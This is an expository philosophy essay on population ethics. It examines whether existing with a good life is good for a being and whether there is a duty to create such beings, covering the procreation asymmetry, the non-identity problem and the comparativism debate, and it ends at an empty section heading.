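# Is there a duty to create beings with good lives, and is existence good for them?

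## What is the difference between "good for the being" and "a duty to create it"?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting who will exist, how many will exist and how well their lives will go. Prospective parents make such choices, and so do governments, usually without thinking about it. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) gives the example of safer roads. The people saved go on to have children and grandchildren, whose wellbeing soon adds up to more than their own, yet economists who put a value on road safety routinely ignore the descendants' wellbeing. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on the answers to two questions about creating happy lives. Is coming into existence with a happy life good for the one who gets that life? And does anyone have a duty, or even some moral reason, to create such a life? A yes to the first question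 does not imply a yes to the second without several further premises, and much of the disagreement in the field is about those premises.

### Four claims about one button

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a deliberately artificial case. Pressing a button would make a person called Eve pop into existence. She would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, and nobody who exists independently of the choice would gain or lose anything. An agent who stands in front of this button might believe any of the following:

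- The welfare claim: Eve's life would be good for Eve.
- The value claim: the world would be better with Eve in it.
- The reason claim: the agent has a moral reason to press the button.
- The duty claim: it would be wrong not to press it.

Welfare here means how well a life goes for the being who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well (candidates include pleasure, satisfied desires and friendship), but the four claims need only the idea of a balance between good and bad. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, counts people as happy when the good elements of their lives objectively outweigh the bad, and as miserable when the bad outweigh the good. A happy being in this sense has a good life, even if it contains a fair amount of grief. On a numerical scale, a good life has welfare above zero, a miserable life has welfare below zero,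 and a life at zero is neither. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, points out that a life spent in a permanent coma is also not worth living, but that a miserable life is worse.

The being must also have moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's sake, whatever the consequences for others. Most of the literature is about people, but Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, uses "person" for any individual with significant moral status. None of the four claims requires Eve to be human.

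If existing is better for Eve than never existing, the value claim seems to follow easily from the welfare claim, since the outcome with Eve in it is better for one person and worse for nobody. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, say that this assumption makes it easy to justify the claim that an ecstatic person makes the world better. But many philosophers reject the assumption. McMahan holds that a life can be good for someone even though its absence would not have been worse for that person. Frick agrees that happy lives can be good in this way, but denies that adding one makes the world better.

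Under the well-known Person Affecting Restriction, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) discuss in *The Value of Existence*, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. This makes being better for someone necessary for an improvement but not sufficient, so the principle does not imply that whatever is good for somebody improves the world.

The reason claim is a further step from the value claim, and Broome calls the connection between what is good and what one ought to do contentious. A utilitarian will hardly notice the step, because on a utilitarian theory the amount of good an act produces settles whether to do it. Pummer rejects it outright. In Pummer's view, an agent must save a drowning child because letting the child die is objectionable from the child's own point of view, and the improvement in the world is no part of the reason. If the agent doesn't press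 the button, Eve never exists, so there is no point of view from which to object.

A more direct argument derives the duty claim from the welfare claim without relying on the value of the world. Thornley sets out the premises in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. The first is that existing with a good life is better for a person than not existing. The second is a dominance principle: if one act is at least as good as another for each person and better for at least one, is not too burdensome for the agent, and violates no moral constraint, then it is wrong to do the other act. Together they imply that not pressing the button is wrong. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises. One might, for instance, restrict the principle to people who would exist if the agent did the other act, which would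 exclude Eve because she exists only if the agent presses the button.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

Whether a moral reason to create a being implies a duty to create it depends on the kind of reason. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act and that other considerations can outweigh. A requiring reason makes an act a duty unless something outweighs it, while a permitting reason can make an act permissible but does nothing to make it a duty. Pummer, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert, explains it with a boulder that is about to crush a stranger. If the agent can stop the boulder without any sacrifice, saving the stranger is a duty. If the agent can stop it only by losing both legs, the requiring reason to save the stranger is just as strong, but the loss of the legs is a strong permitting reason not to help, so the agent may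 do either. Getting muddy shoes would also be a permitting reason, but one far too weak to make it permissible not to help.

Earl applies a similar distinction to procreation. Earl thinks people who deny that there is a moral reason to create happy people are denying a requiring reason, the kind that can ground an obligation. They can consistently add that creating a happy person would be praiseworthy, or supererogatory (good beyond what duty requires). Earl takes no position on whether it is.

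This clarification matters in the button case because pressing the button requires no sacrifice from the agent and harms no one. If there is a requiring reason to create Eve, even a weak one, nothing outweighs it, and not pressing the button is wrong. So someone who thinks there is some reason to create Eve, but no duty, must say that the reason is of another kind, not just that it is weak.

Permitting reasons also help explain why it can be permissible to create people even though almost every real life contains some suffering. Pummer's next case is Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Pummer holds that her suffering provides a requiring reason not to create her. If her happiness counted for nothing, it would be wrong to create her, and wrong to have nearly any child. Pummer therefore treats the happiness as a permitting reason, which can defeat the objection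 from suffering without making it a duty to create anyone.

McMahan had identified the same structure earlier and was suspicious of it. The common view of procreation requires that the good things in a possible life can cancel the bad things in it but give no positive reason to create the life. Elsewhere in ethics, good things both cancel bad things and give positive reasons to act. McMahan calls the restriction ad hoc and admits he has no explanation for it. A defender of the common view does seem to need one, since the term "permitting reason" only describes the pattern.

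### The procreation asymmetry

The common view goes back to Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which answered the stock objection that, if utilitarianism is true, people must have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson first set aside a child's effects on others. If a boy would bring peace to the world, that is a good reason to have him, but it has nothing to do with his own happiness. The question is whether his happiness alone is a reason to have him.

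Narveson argued that there is no duty to create beings with good lives, because utilitarian duties arise only from changes in somebody's happiness. Suppose the king of an imaginary country, Fervia, announces a great increase in the Fervians' general happiness, but only because he is about to annex a city of very happy Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier. The birth of a happy child raises the average in the same way. Narveson argued that being born doesn't make the child happier either, because the child has no earlier or alternative condition to compare with its life.

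Narveson argues that misery is different because of the logical form of duties. An agent satisfies the duty not to inflict suffering if nobody exists to suffer, or if somebody exists and the agent does not make that person suffer. Breaking the duty requires an actual sufferer. Parents who have no child break no duty to make their child happy, but parents who knowingly have a miserable child do break the duty not to inflict misery. Narveson summed this up in a 1973 essay with the remark, which Broome calls famous, that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". Much later, Narveson described the main point of the 1967 paper in nearly the same terms.

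McMahan (1981) named "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*. On this view, the prospect that a person's life would be "worse than no life at all" gives "a strong moral reason for not bringing him into existence", while the prospect of a life worth living "provides no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" for creating them. The words in brackets allow a milder view, on which there is some reason to create happy lives, but most later versions omit those words. McMahan also objected to Narveson that if conceiving a child affects it neither for better nor for worse, that may explain why nobody has to create a happy child, but not why it is wrong to create a miserable one.

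Later authors have stated the asymmetry in three ways, which Thornley sorts by subject:

| Version | The miserable life | The happy life |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | It is wrong to create it | It is not wrong to leave it uncreated |
| Reasons | Its misery is a reason not to create it | Its happiness is no reason to create it |
| Value | Adding it makes the outcome worse | Adding it does not make the outcome better |

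*The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) uses the duty version, and Earl regards the choice between duties and reasons as mostly one of style. That is plausible so long as "reason" means a requiring reason. The value version, which Thornley traces to Nils Holtug, is independent of the other two, since one can accept it and reject them, or the reverse. Frick accepts the asymmetries about reasons and value, and derives the one about value from the one about reasons. Pummer's earlier essay, *Adding Happy People*, held that happy people make the world better in one way, and that there is about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Pummer's 2024 paper defends the asymmetry about duty and takes no view on value. It drops the earlier claim about reasons without having to retract the one about value.

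Most criticism of the asymmetry concerns the half about happy lives. Aaron (2022) calls this half "the no reason claim" and argues that its defenders' analogies with other parts of morality fail.

### The non-identity problem

Any explanation of the asymmetry has to deal with a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a life at welfare 30. If she waits three months, which is no burden to her, she will have a child at welfare 80. That child will come from a different egg and sperm, and so will be a different person. Almost everyone thinks she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to say whom she has made worse off, because the child at 30 has a good life and would otherwise never have existed.

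In another case, a woman is already pregnant and can raise her child's welfare from 30 to 80 through a simple procedure with no downsides. If she declines, that same child is worse off by 50. Frick reports that people judge the reasons in the two cases to be comparable in strength, although no one is worse off by 50 in the postponed conception case.

This is the non-identity problem, and it also applies to public policy. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that even a split-second change in the timing of conception will probably produce a different person. Large policies change when many people conceive, so after a couple of centuries, a reckless climate policy would leave the world with an entirely different population than a careful one would. If the people living under the reckless policy still had good lives, they could not complain that it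 had made them worse off.

The problem challenges a natural defence of leaving Eve's button alone, namely that nobody is worse off if Eve never exists, because the same reasoning would also justify the woman's choice not to wait. An impersonal theory such as the total view, on which the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare, implies that her choice is wrong, but it also counts Eve's absence as a loss. Many people want a theory on which it is permissible to have no child, permissible to have the child at 80, and wrong to have the child at 30 when one could just as easily have the child at 80. Such a theory would give people a reason to choose 80 over 30 if they are going to have a child, but that is not by itself a reason to have one.

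### Four combinations

If the welfare claim and the reason claim are independent, four positions should be possible, and at least three of them appear in the work discussed above. The grid uses "good for the being" broadly, so a life can count as good for someone even if never existing would not have been worse for them.

| | There is a moral reason or duty to create the being | There is no such reason or duty |
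|---|---|---|
| Existence with a good life is good for the being | McMahan | Frick |
| Existence with a good life is not good for the being | The total view, combined with a denial that existing benefits anyone | Narveson |

In his 2009 paper, McMahan concedes that there is a moral reason to create lives worth living, though it is weaker than the reason against creating miserable ones. His 1981 paper had allowed roughly this in brackets. He classifies the reason as impersonal because Eve does not exist at the time of the choice, so he does not think the agent would be acting for her sake. Frick accepts that existence can be good for Eve but denies that this gives anyone a reason to create her. Narveson's place in the grid needs a small qualification, since his 1967 paper denies only that birth has made the child happier, not that the child is happy.

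Broome comes close to the combination in the lower left. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote his denial that it can ever be better for a person to live than never to have lived. They also note that he does not accept the Person Affecting Restriction, so on his view the world may be better with Eve in it even if existing is not better for her. Broome denies that adding people is neutral in value, but in the 2005 paper he leaves duty aside and allows that neutrality may be defensible as a thesis about what one ought to do.

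## Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

Comparativists hold that existing can be better or worse for a being than never existing. On their view, Eve's sixty years of happiness may be better for her than no life at all. Noncomparativists hold that existing is neither better for her than never existing, nor worse, nor equally good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz stress that the question is about a life of a certain quality, not the value of mere existence.

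According to an old Jewish joke, life is so terrible that it would be better never to have been born, but hardly anyone is so lucky. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010) quote the joke in *Better to Be Than Not to BE?*, along with Freud's explanation that it is nonsense because someone who is never born is not a person, so nothing can be best for him. Broome turned much the same thought into an argument.

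### Broome's argument

Applied to Eve, it has five steps:

1. Suppose it is better for Eve to live than never to have lived.
2. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".
4. So never living could not have been worse for her.
5. So it is not better for Eve to live than never to have lived.

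The argument also works with "better" and "worse" swapped, which makes it harder to accept. Bykvist and Campbell describe Tommy, a child with a painful condition whose life is utterly miserable. If Broome is right, existing is no worse for Tommy than never existing would have been. Nebel's asymmetric comparativism, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, holds that existing is worse for Tommy but treats good lives as incomparable with non-existence. Roberts (2003) thought this kind of argument might threaten person-based ethics far more seriously than Parfit's example of two medical programmes, which is sometimes used as a counterexample to it.

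### A relation between two states and a person

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that if Eve had never lived, that would not have been worse for her. They think comparativists can accept this too, because in their view step 2 does not follow from step 1.

On their account, "better for" is a relation between three things: a person, the state of living this life and the state of never living. A relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. States are abstract, so the state of Eve's never living can exist, as a way things might have been, even while Eve is alive. But people are concrete, and Eve exists only if she lives. So all three things exist, and the relation can hold, if she lives but not if she never does.

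Since "worse" is the converse of "better", step 1 implies that never living *is* worse for Eve than living, but not that never living *would have been* worse for her if she had never lived. Broome's argument depends on this distinction.

Broome needs a principle to get from one claim to the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the likely candidate Subjunctive Connection 1: outcome A is better for a person than outcome B only if B would be worse for her than A if B came about. Krister Bykvist has proposed a similar principle, Accessibility, which says that two outcomes must rank the same for a person whichever of them comes about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept Subjunctive Connection 1 when the person exists in both outcomes. When she exists only in A, they hold that A can be better for her even though B would not be worse for her if B came about.

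They argue that the unrestricted principle seems obvious because people nearly always compare outcomes in which the person exists either way. This is their answer to the suspicion that they restrict the principle only to escape the argument. The unrestricted principle also fails for related notions such as preference, as Bykvist concedes. For example, a man can prefer never having been born to the life he has, although he would have had no preferences if he had never been born.

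Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, gives a different reason to doubt Accessibility. Suppose Eve exists, and let W be the possible world most like ours in which she doesn't. Of the worlds in which she does exist, the one most like W need not be ours, and her life there may go much better or worse than her actual life. So the life that "existing" stands for in the comparison may depend on which world is actual.

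Roberts writes that it would have been better for a woman called Nora never to have existed. This sounds like ordinary speech, not an absurdity, so it seems to count against Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. They explain that such a sentence ranks two states for Nora and implies that the better one is not actual. It leaves open what would be true of Nora if the better state were actual. The claim becomes absurd only if one adds that never existing would have been better for Nora *if she had not existed*.

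Rabinowicz put the reply to Broome and Bykvist at a workshop in Leipzig in 2000. Parfit had come close to it in 1984, when he observed that because a person does exist, we can refer to them when describing the alternative in which they never existed. But he concluded only that causing people to exist can be good for them, not that it can be better for them.

I find no flaw in the logic of the reply, but it has a price.

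On one view, existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing only if that person exists. Pummer calls this view Limited Comparativism in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*. Suppose an agent can press a button that would create Eve, who would have a good life. If the agent presses it, Eve can truly think that living is better for her than never having lived. If the agent doesn't, there is nobody for whom never existing is worse.

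### What a guardian angel would prefer

Answering Broome does not show that existing is better for Eve, and one natural account of "better for" implies that it isn't. On that account, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the Welfare Level Connection, an outcome is better for a person if and only if the person has higher welfare in it. Eve has no welfare level in an outcome where she never exists, so her actual welfare cannot be higher than her welfare there.

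Arrhenius and Rabinowicz propose a looser connection between welfare and what is better for a person. They imagine that Eve has a guardian angel who cares only about her interests. One outcome is better for Eve than another if and only if the angel would prefer it for her sake. If Eve exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one in which her welfare is higher. If she exists in only one, the angel prefers her existence if her life has positive welfare and her non-existence if it has negative welfare. On this view, higher welfare is always better for a person, but an outcome can be better for her even when there are not two welfare levels to compare.

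The angel may only be a device for working out what is better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider a more ambitious reading, on which A is better for a person than B if and only if one ought to prefer A to B for that person's sake. They point out that this analysis is circular if "for that person's sake" means "caring only about what is better for that person", and may be too broad if it means something else. For example, perhaps one ought to want a friend, for the friend's own sake, to feel sorrow at the suffering of others, since that makes for a better person, but the sorrow is not obviously good for the friend. They are inclined to accept the circularity because a circular analysis can still show how two concepts are connected.

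That is a fair defence of the analysis, but a noncomparativist who doubts that existing is better for Eve will also doubt that an angel ought to prefer it for her sake. The proposal therefore shows how comparativism could be true but gives a doubter little reason to believe it.

Another problem concerns what the relation compares. An abstract state exists whether or not it obtains, so it seems odd to say that the state itself is better for Eve. Surely it is the state's *obtaining* that is better for her. But her existence and her non-existence cannot both obtain, so the obtaining of one can't stand in any relation to the obtaining of the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this difficulty affects every comparison between incompatible outcomes, including the most ordinary ones. One could solve the general problem by comparing the degrees of goodness that the outcomes would have for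 a person, but non-existence has no such degree, so it could not be compared. They reject this solution because they think betterness is more basic than goodness, since we arrive at degrees of goodness only by first making comparisons. They cite Broome for the same view.

### Zero welfare for those who never exist

Other comparativists still hold that what is "better for" someone depends on welfare levels, and they assign a level to non-existence. Roberts argues that where Nora does not exist she has no properties, and that an empty set of properties adds up to zero wellbeing. On this view, a miserable life is worse for her than never existing because its wellbeing is below zero. Matthew Adler tentatively makes a similar proposal, assigning a utility of zero to potential people in outcomes where they do not exist. In *On the value of coming into existence* (2001), Holtug argued that coming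 into existence can benefit or harm a person, and that in an important sense not coming into existence can too. Holtug also defined zero value for a being as value that is neither good nor bad for it, though Bykvist and Campbell report that he has since dropped the definition.

The proposal puts existence and non-existence on one scale, so comparing them is simple arithmetic, but it treats having no welfare as having zero welfare, and these are different. Bykvist and Campbell draw an analogy with temperature: something at zero degrees can be warmer or colder than other things, while something with no temperature cannot. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz add that Roberts seems to contradict herself, since she says that the non-existent Nora has no properties but also gives her the property of having zero wellbeing.

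Johansson thinks Roberts and Holtug get both the metaphysics and the theory of value wrong. A thing with no capacity for mental states plausibly has no welfare level, and Nora has no such capacity in a world where she doesn't exist. The fact that she *could* have had mental states doesn't give her that capacity, just as Johansson has no capacity to fly even if he flies in some possible world.

Johansson also doubts that the zero value matters as much as the debate suggests. Anyone who thinks existing is better for a person because of what it leads to will probably say that non-existence has *negative* value for that person in the same derivative sense, because it rules out a good life. Johansson is himself a comparativist, meaning that he believes existence can be better for a person than non-existence. His account, like Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's, violates Accessibility.

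### Comparing lives

Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, consider the argument that noncomparativism, the view that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, follows from basic metaphysics because merely possible people do not exist. They think this argument proves too much, since its crucial premise implies that no world is better than any other for any person. They suggest that "better for Eve" relates two possible lives, or ways things might go for Eve, rather than involving Eve herself, so the relation can hold even if she never exists.

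Their account does not by itself make comparativism true, and they do not claim that it does. It leaves open whether never existing counts as one of the ways things might go for Eve. Pummer describes a version on which it does, because in a world without Eve her name refers to a "null life", which is worse than a happy one. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz understand them, Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve make the more radical suggestion that persons are themselves abstract objects, which exist whether or not anyone lives as them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that abstract objects have no bodies, make no decisions and cannot be happy or sad. Greaves and Cusbert avoid that objection because they treat only lives as abstract.

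### Merely possible persons

Ingmar Persson, in the book *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), accepts the conclusion that Broome found absurd. Persson thinks that never existing is worse for beings who never exist than a good life would have been. Bykvist and Campbell point out that his argument, as he states it, compares two facts that cannot both be facts, and they repair it as follows:

1. For a merely possible being, non-existence is neither good nor bad overall.
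2. Anything neither good nor bad overall for a being is worse for it than something good overall for it.
3. So, for a merely possible being, non-existence is worse than an existence that is good overall for it.

The repaired argument is valid, but Bykvist and Campbell reject both premises. Premise 2 treats whatever is neither good nor bad for a being as neutral for it. The fact that two and two make four, for example, is neither good nor bad for anyone. But plausibly it has no value for people at all, not even neutral value, and so is not worse for them than a pleasure.

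Premise 1 assumes that there are merely possible beings. Persson infers this from the fact that some beings could begin to exist in the future. The pope could have two children, but it does not follow that there are, in any sense, two possible children of the pope. The inference would need the Barcan formula, a disputed principle of modal logic according to which, if there could be something with a certain feature, there is something that could have that feature. Persson has said that he did not mean to rely on it.

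Tommy's case makes the problem worse. Suppose he had never lived and some merely possible being had "existed" in his place. If that being is Tommy, then he has a body in one world but no location or causal powers in another, even though concrete things seem to be essentially concrete. If it is not Tommy, then we can't learn how things are for him from how they are for it.

Persson also argues from an analogy with anencephalic infants, who never become conscious. He says that nothing is good or bad for such an infant, yet its condition is worse for it than a good conscious life, and that the same can be said of beings who never exist. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the infant is at least a living animal. They add that even the claim about the infant depends on what we are. If a capacity for consciousness is essential to us, giving the infant a working brain would create a new being, and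 the infant would gain nothing.

Pummer is more sympathetic to merely possible persons, partly because he has an independent argument for comparativism. Suppose that being a person requires having enough of some property that comes in fine degrees, such as a psychological capacity. Pummer then compares two cases:

- **Death:** for one second, a thing has just enough of the property, so a person, Lucy, exists. Then it perishes. Had it survived and developed, Lucy would have had eighty years of good life.
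- **Nonexistence:** for one second, a thing has slightly too little of the property, so no person exists. Then it perishes. Had it had more and survived, Lucy would have existed and had eighty years of good life.

Lucy's death deprives her of eighty good years. If she could have lived 1,080 years, she loses far more, and Pummer assumes that the badness of such losses has no upper limit. On the noncomparativist view, if Lucy never exists, nothing is worse for her, however long her life would have been. The view therefore implies that a tiny difference in one property can make an unlimited difference in value. Pummer finds this implausible, so he gives up noncomparativism. His argument also counts against Limited Comparativism, because the argument implies that never existing is worse for Lucy even though she never exists.

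One could object that it may be indeterminate whether the thing is a person. Pummer replies that it would then be indeterminate whether the difference in value is enormous, which seems to him about as bad. He admits that not everyone shares the intuition. A noncomparativist can say that it matters enormously whether there is anyone to suffer a loss, so a small difference that determines whether there is such a person will matter enormously too.

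To make sense of his conclusion, Pummer is drawn to Timothy Williamson's view that everything exists necessarily. On this view, Lucy exists even if she never lives a concrete life, so there is someone for whom never living could be worse. Williamson leaves open whether anything can be better or worse for such a being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt it, because a merely possible person has at most a range of merely possible welfare levels.

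### Nothing to compare

Besides Broome's argument, noncomparativists can appeal to two objections to comparativism that Bader raises in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*. The first is that a betterness relation needs things to relate. Like Greaves and Cusbert, Bader takes "better for Eve" to compare lives of Eve's, but concludes that if she never exists, there is no second life to compare with the one she would have had. The second is that goodness requires good-making features. A life is good or bad because of what it is like, and a life that nobody lives isn't like anything. In *The asymmetry*, Bader concludes that the value of non-existence for a person is undefined, not zero.

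The objection about missing lives is the weaker of the two, because it depends on what the relation compares. If the relation holds between two states and a living person, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz propose, nothing is missing. The objection about good-making features is harder to answer. Even someone who believes in a null life must explain why its value is zero when it contains nothing that could give it any value.

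Noncomparativists must also explain what makes a miserable life miserable if it is not worse than non-existence. Bader compares the life with shorter versions of itself. In the clearest case, the value of the life so far falls constantly, so the life would have been better the sooner it ended. This explains what is wrong with Tommy's life without comparing it with no life at all. But the account requires every good or bad in a life to count for less the shorter the life is, which rules out goods that are equally good however long the life lasts.

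Comparativists can also point out that people with good lives are commonly glad to exist and seem to have reason to be. The simplest explanation is that existing is better for them than never existing. According to Pummer, Bader thinks people easily confuse this gladness with being glad to be *still* alive, which only involves a comparison with an earlier death.

*Glad to be alive* (Piller 2023) may be the best comparativist answer to Bader because it concedes so much. Piller accepts that a person's non-existence falls outside the categories of personal value, and defends comparisons only for people who exist. He argues that if one thing satisfies a standard and another does not, we can infer that the first satisfies it better, whatever the reason the second fails. A sharp knife meets the standard for cutting better than a blunt one, which happens to fail it, and better than a number, which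 could not possibly meet it. Likewise, Eve's life meets the standard of being good for her and her non-existence does not, so her life meets it better. Non-existence can fail this standard without having a welfare level or any good-making features.

Noncomparativists will question the step from "satisfies the standard better" to "is better for her". Bykvist and Campbell hold that one thing can be better for a being than another only if both have value for it, just as one thing can be taller than another only if both have height. In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) gives examples that seem to show betterness without value, but also several reasons to be suspicious of it. Piller's inference fails if "better" works like "taller", but if it can work like "satisfies the standard better", Bader's objection about good-making features loses most of its force.

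### What remains open about duty

Even if the comparativists are right, it does not follow that there is a duty to press Eve's button, although pressing it requires no sacrifice. On the limited version of their view, not pressing it is worse for nobody, so anyone who bases duties on what is worse for people has no ground for a duty to press it. Bader notes that a total view based entirely on what is good for persons would need the unrestricted version. Even that version may not be enough to establish a duty. According to Pummer, Roberts holds that never existing can be worse for those who never exist, but that this kind of loss does not matter morally.

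Noncomparativism does not rule out a moral reason to create Eve either, though Persson argues that it does. Suppose an agent can either create A, who would have a good life, or benefit B, who exists anyway. If the agent creates A, this may most benefit the beings who count. If the agent helps B instead, A never exists and so does not count, which means the agent has again most benefited the beings who count. Persson concludes that a reason to create A that did not rest on a comparison would disappear whenever the agent failed to act on it.

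Bykvist and Campbell reply that this follows only if reasons depend on who actually exists. They suggest instead that the fact that an act would result in someone existing with a good life is a reason to do it, whoever ends up existing. A duty needs a requiring reason, and they do not say whether this is one. Bader denies that there is any such reason, because he thinks goodness can favour an act only by making it better than the alternative. If he is right, Eve's life could be very good for her and still give the agent no reason to press the button.

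## Can a life be good for someone without being better than never existing?

Eve's life might be good for her even if it is no better for her than never existing. This good would be noncomparative, meaning its absence would not have been worse for her. Parfit (1984) defends this view in *Reasons and Persons* by considering two requirements that an objector might place on benefits.

Under the Two-State Requirement, we benefit people only if we make them better off than they would otherwise have been at that time. Creating Eve seems to fail this test, because she would not have been worse off if she had never existed. Parfit answers by comparing starting a life with saving one. Suppose a stranger saves Eve from drowning when she is forty. If she is now better off than she would be if she were dead, then being dead counts as a state in which someone can be worse off, and it is hard to see why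 never existing shouldn't count too. If she is not better off, the requirement implies that the rescue did not benefit her, so the requirement needs an exception for saving lives. An objector who allows that exception needs a reason not to allow a similar one for starting lives.

Under the Full Comparative Requirement, we benefit people only if we do what is better for them. Rescuing Eve meets this requirement, since dying can be worse for her without putting her in a worse state. Parfit admits that creating her does not, but he thinks this is a special case. When an event would be good for someone, it would have been worse for that person if the event had not happened, unless the event is their coming to exist.

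Noncomparative goods can still differ in size. Parfit's example is Jack, whose depression makes his life only just worth living, and Jill, whose life is well worth living. Causing Jack to exist was good for him, but much less good than causing Jill to exist was for her. This doesn't imply that never existing is bad for merely possible people. Parfit calls existence a "peculiar benefit" and claims only that believing in it is defensible. Anyone who rejects this benefit because it lacks a feature that all other benefits share is assuming that every benefit must have that feature. Parfit (2017) relied more heavily on such "existential benefits", using them in person-affecting principles meant to solve the non-identity problem.

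### For whose sake?

McMahan also accepts noncomparative goods, and distinguishes three kinds of value:

| Kind of value | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-affecting | Something is better or worse for an individual | Relieving an existing person's pain |
| Noncomparative | Something is good or bad for an individual, but its absence would not have been worse or better for that individual | Eve's coming to exist |
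| Impersonal | Something makes the world better or worse, apart from being good or bad for anyone | The diversity of species |

Impersonal value is always comparative, so if Eve's life is impersonally good, the world would be impersonally worse without it, other things being equal. Impersonal value and value for a person often overlap, since a person's suffering is bad for that person and also makes the world worse. But they conflict if a wrongdoer deserves some harm, because the harm is then impersonally good but bad for the wrongdoer.

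McMahan recognises only two kinds of moral reason, individual-affecting and impersonal, and counts any reason to create Eve for the good in her life as impersonal. When the agent decides whether to press the button, there is nobody who exists, or will exist either way, for whose sake the agent could press it. The agent can aim to add noncomparative good to the world, which must be good for someone, but cannot aim to give that good to Eve. McMahan also counts the reason not to create Tommy, whose life would be miserable, as impersonal. Creating Tommy would be bad for him but not worse for him than never existing, and if he is never created, there is nobody for whom that is better.

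People often act for the sake of future generations, so it can't matter much that Eve does not exist *yet*. The argument must rely on the fact that her existence depends on the choice. But a case in McMahan's *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013) suggests that this fact is not enough either. An agent can create a person, P, who will live to eighty, create P with a life that ends at sixty, or create nobody. The longer life is better for P, and McMahan thinks the extra twenty years matter just as much as they would for an existing person. So an agent who is going to create P can apparently choose the longer life for P's sake, although P's existence depends on the choice.

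Eve, then, differs from P in that no alternative is worse for her. McMahan must assume that only comparative value can ground a reason to act for someone's sake, and he offers little support for this beyond saying that noncomparative badness "seems insufficient". The assumption is hardest to accept in Tommy's case. If a couple learned that any child of theirs would be in constant agony, and so decided not to conceive, they would naturally say they did this for the child's sake. Pummer likewise derives the reason not to create suffering from the point of view of the one who would suffer.

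The classification may matter less than it seems, because an impersonal reason can still be a reason. McMahan's Symmetry Argument starts from two claims: creating Tommy is noncomparatively bad for him, and there is an impersonal reason not to do what is noncomparatively bad for someone. If there is an equally strong reason to do what is noncomparatively good for someone, there is a reason to create Eve. One might object that nobody goes without a benefit if the agent doesn't create Eve. But by the same reasoning, nobody escapes a harm if the agent doesn't create Tommy, so we could no longer explain the reason against creating him as a reason not to harm.

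McMahan finds the conclusion too strong, partly because it would make the reason to create a happy person as strong as the reason to give existing people equivalent benefits. But he thinks noncomparative benefits have some moral weight. In a non-identity case where someone can create either a person who lives happily to eighty or a different person who lives equally happily to sixty, there seems to be a reason to choose the longer life.

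McMahan allows that the reason to give a noncomparative benefit at all may be weaker than this. He thinks people have no general duty to have children because other reasons normally outweigh this one. In the case of Eve's button, there are no such reasons.

McMahan also explains why comparative benefits might matter more. Suppose the agent can either create the eighty-year person instead of the sixty-year person, or give twenty more years to someone who will exist anyway and would otherwise die at sixty. If the agent chooses the first option, the person who dies at sixty can think, bitterly and correctly, that the choice deprived him of twenty years. No one could correctly think that if the agent chose the second.

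### A challenge to noncomparative goods

All of this assumes that outcomes can be good for someone in a noncomparative sense. Rabenberg (2024) denies this in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, but accepts that one outcome can be better or worse for someone than another.

The argument uses the idea of two things being *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. A trip to the cinema and a trip to the zoo might be on a par for you. If they were equally good, slightly tastier popcorn would make the cinema better than the zoo, and it need not. Rabenberg then compares four outcomes:

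- **A:** 100 hours of unconsciousness.
- **A+:** the same, except that the last minute is moderately pleasant.
- **A−:** the same as A, except that the last minute is moderately painful.
- **B:** 100 hours of a complex mixture of intense pain and intense pleasure.

With the right details, A and B are on a par for you, and a single minute makes too little difference to change that, so A+ and A− are also on a par with B. Rabenberg argues that anything on a par with something good for you is also good for you. So if A+ is good for you, B is too, and therefore so is A−. But A− is surely not good for you, so A+ isn't either. If a minute of pleasure at no cost isn't good for you, it is doubtful that anything is. Similar arguments apply to "bad" and "neutral".

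People who deny that things can be on a par don't face this problem. Others could deny that goodness carries over from A+ to B. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposes a fourth category, "undistinguished", for things that are neither good, bad nor neutral, and B might belong there. Rabenberg objects that a good outcome would then not be better than a comparable outcome that isn't good.

Rabenberg also believes we would lose nothing important by giving up noncomparative goodness. The ethics of procreation may be an exception. Someone who gives up noncomparative goodness and also denies that existence can be compared with non-existence has no obvious way to say that Eve's life is good for her and Tommy's is bad for him. Bader's account, which compares a life with shorter versions of itself, might provide a way, but only if it works.

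### Nebel's asymmetric comparativism

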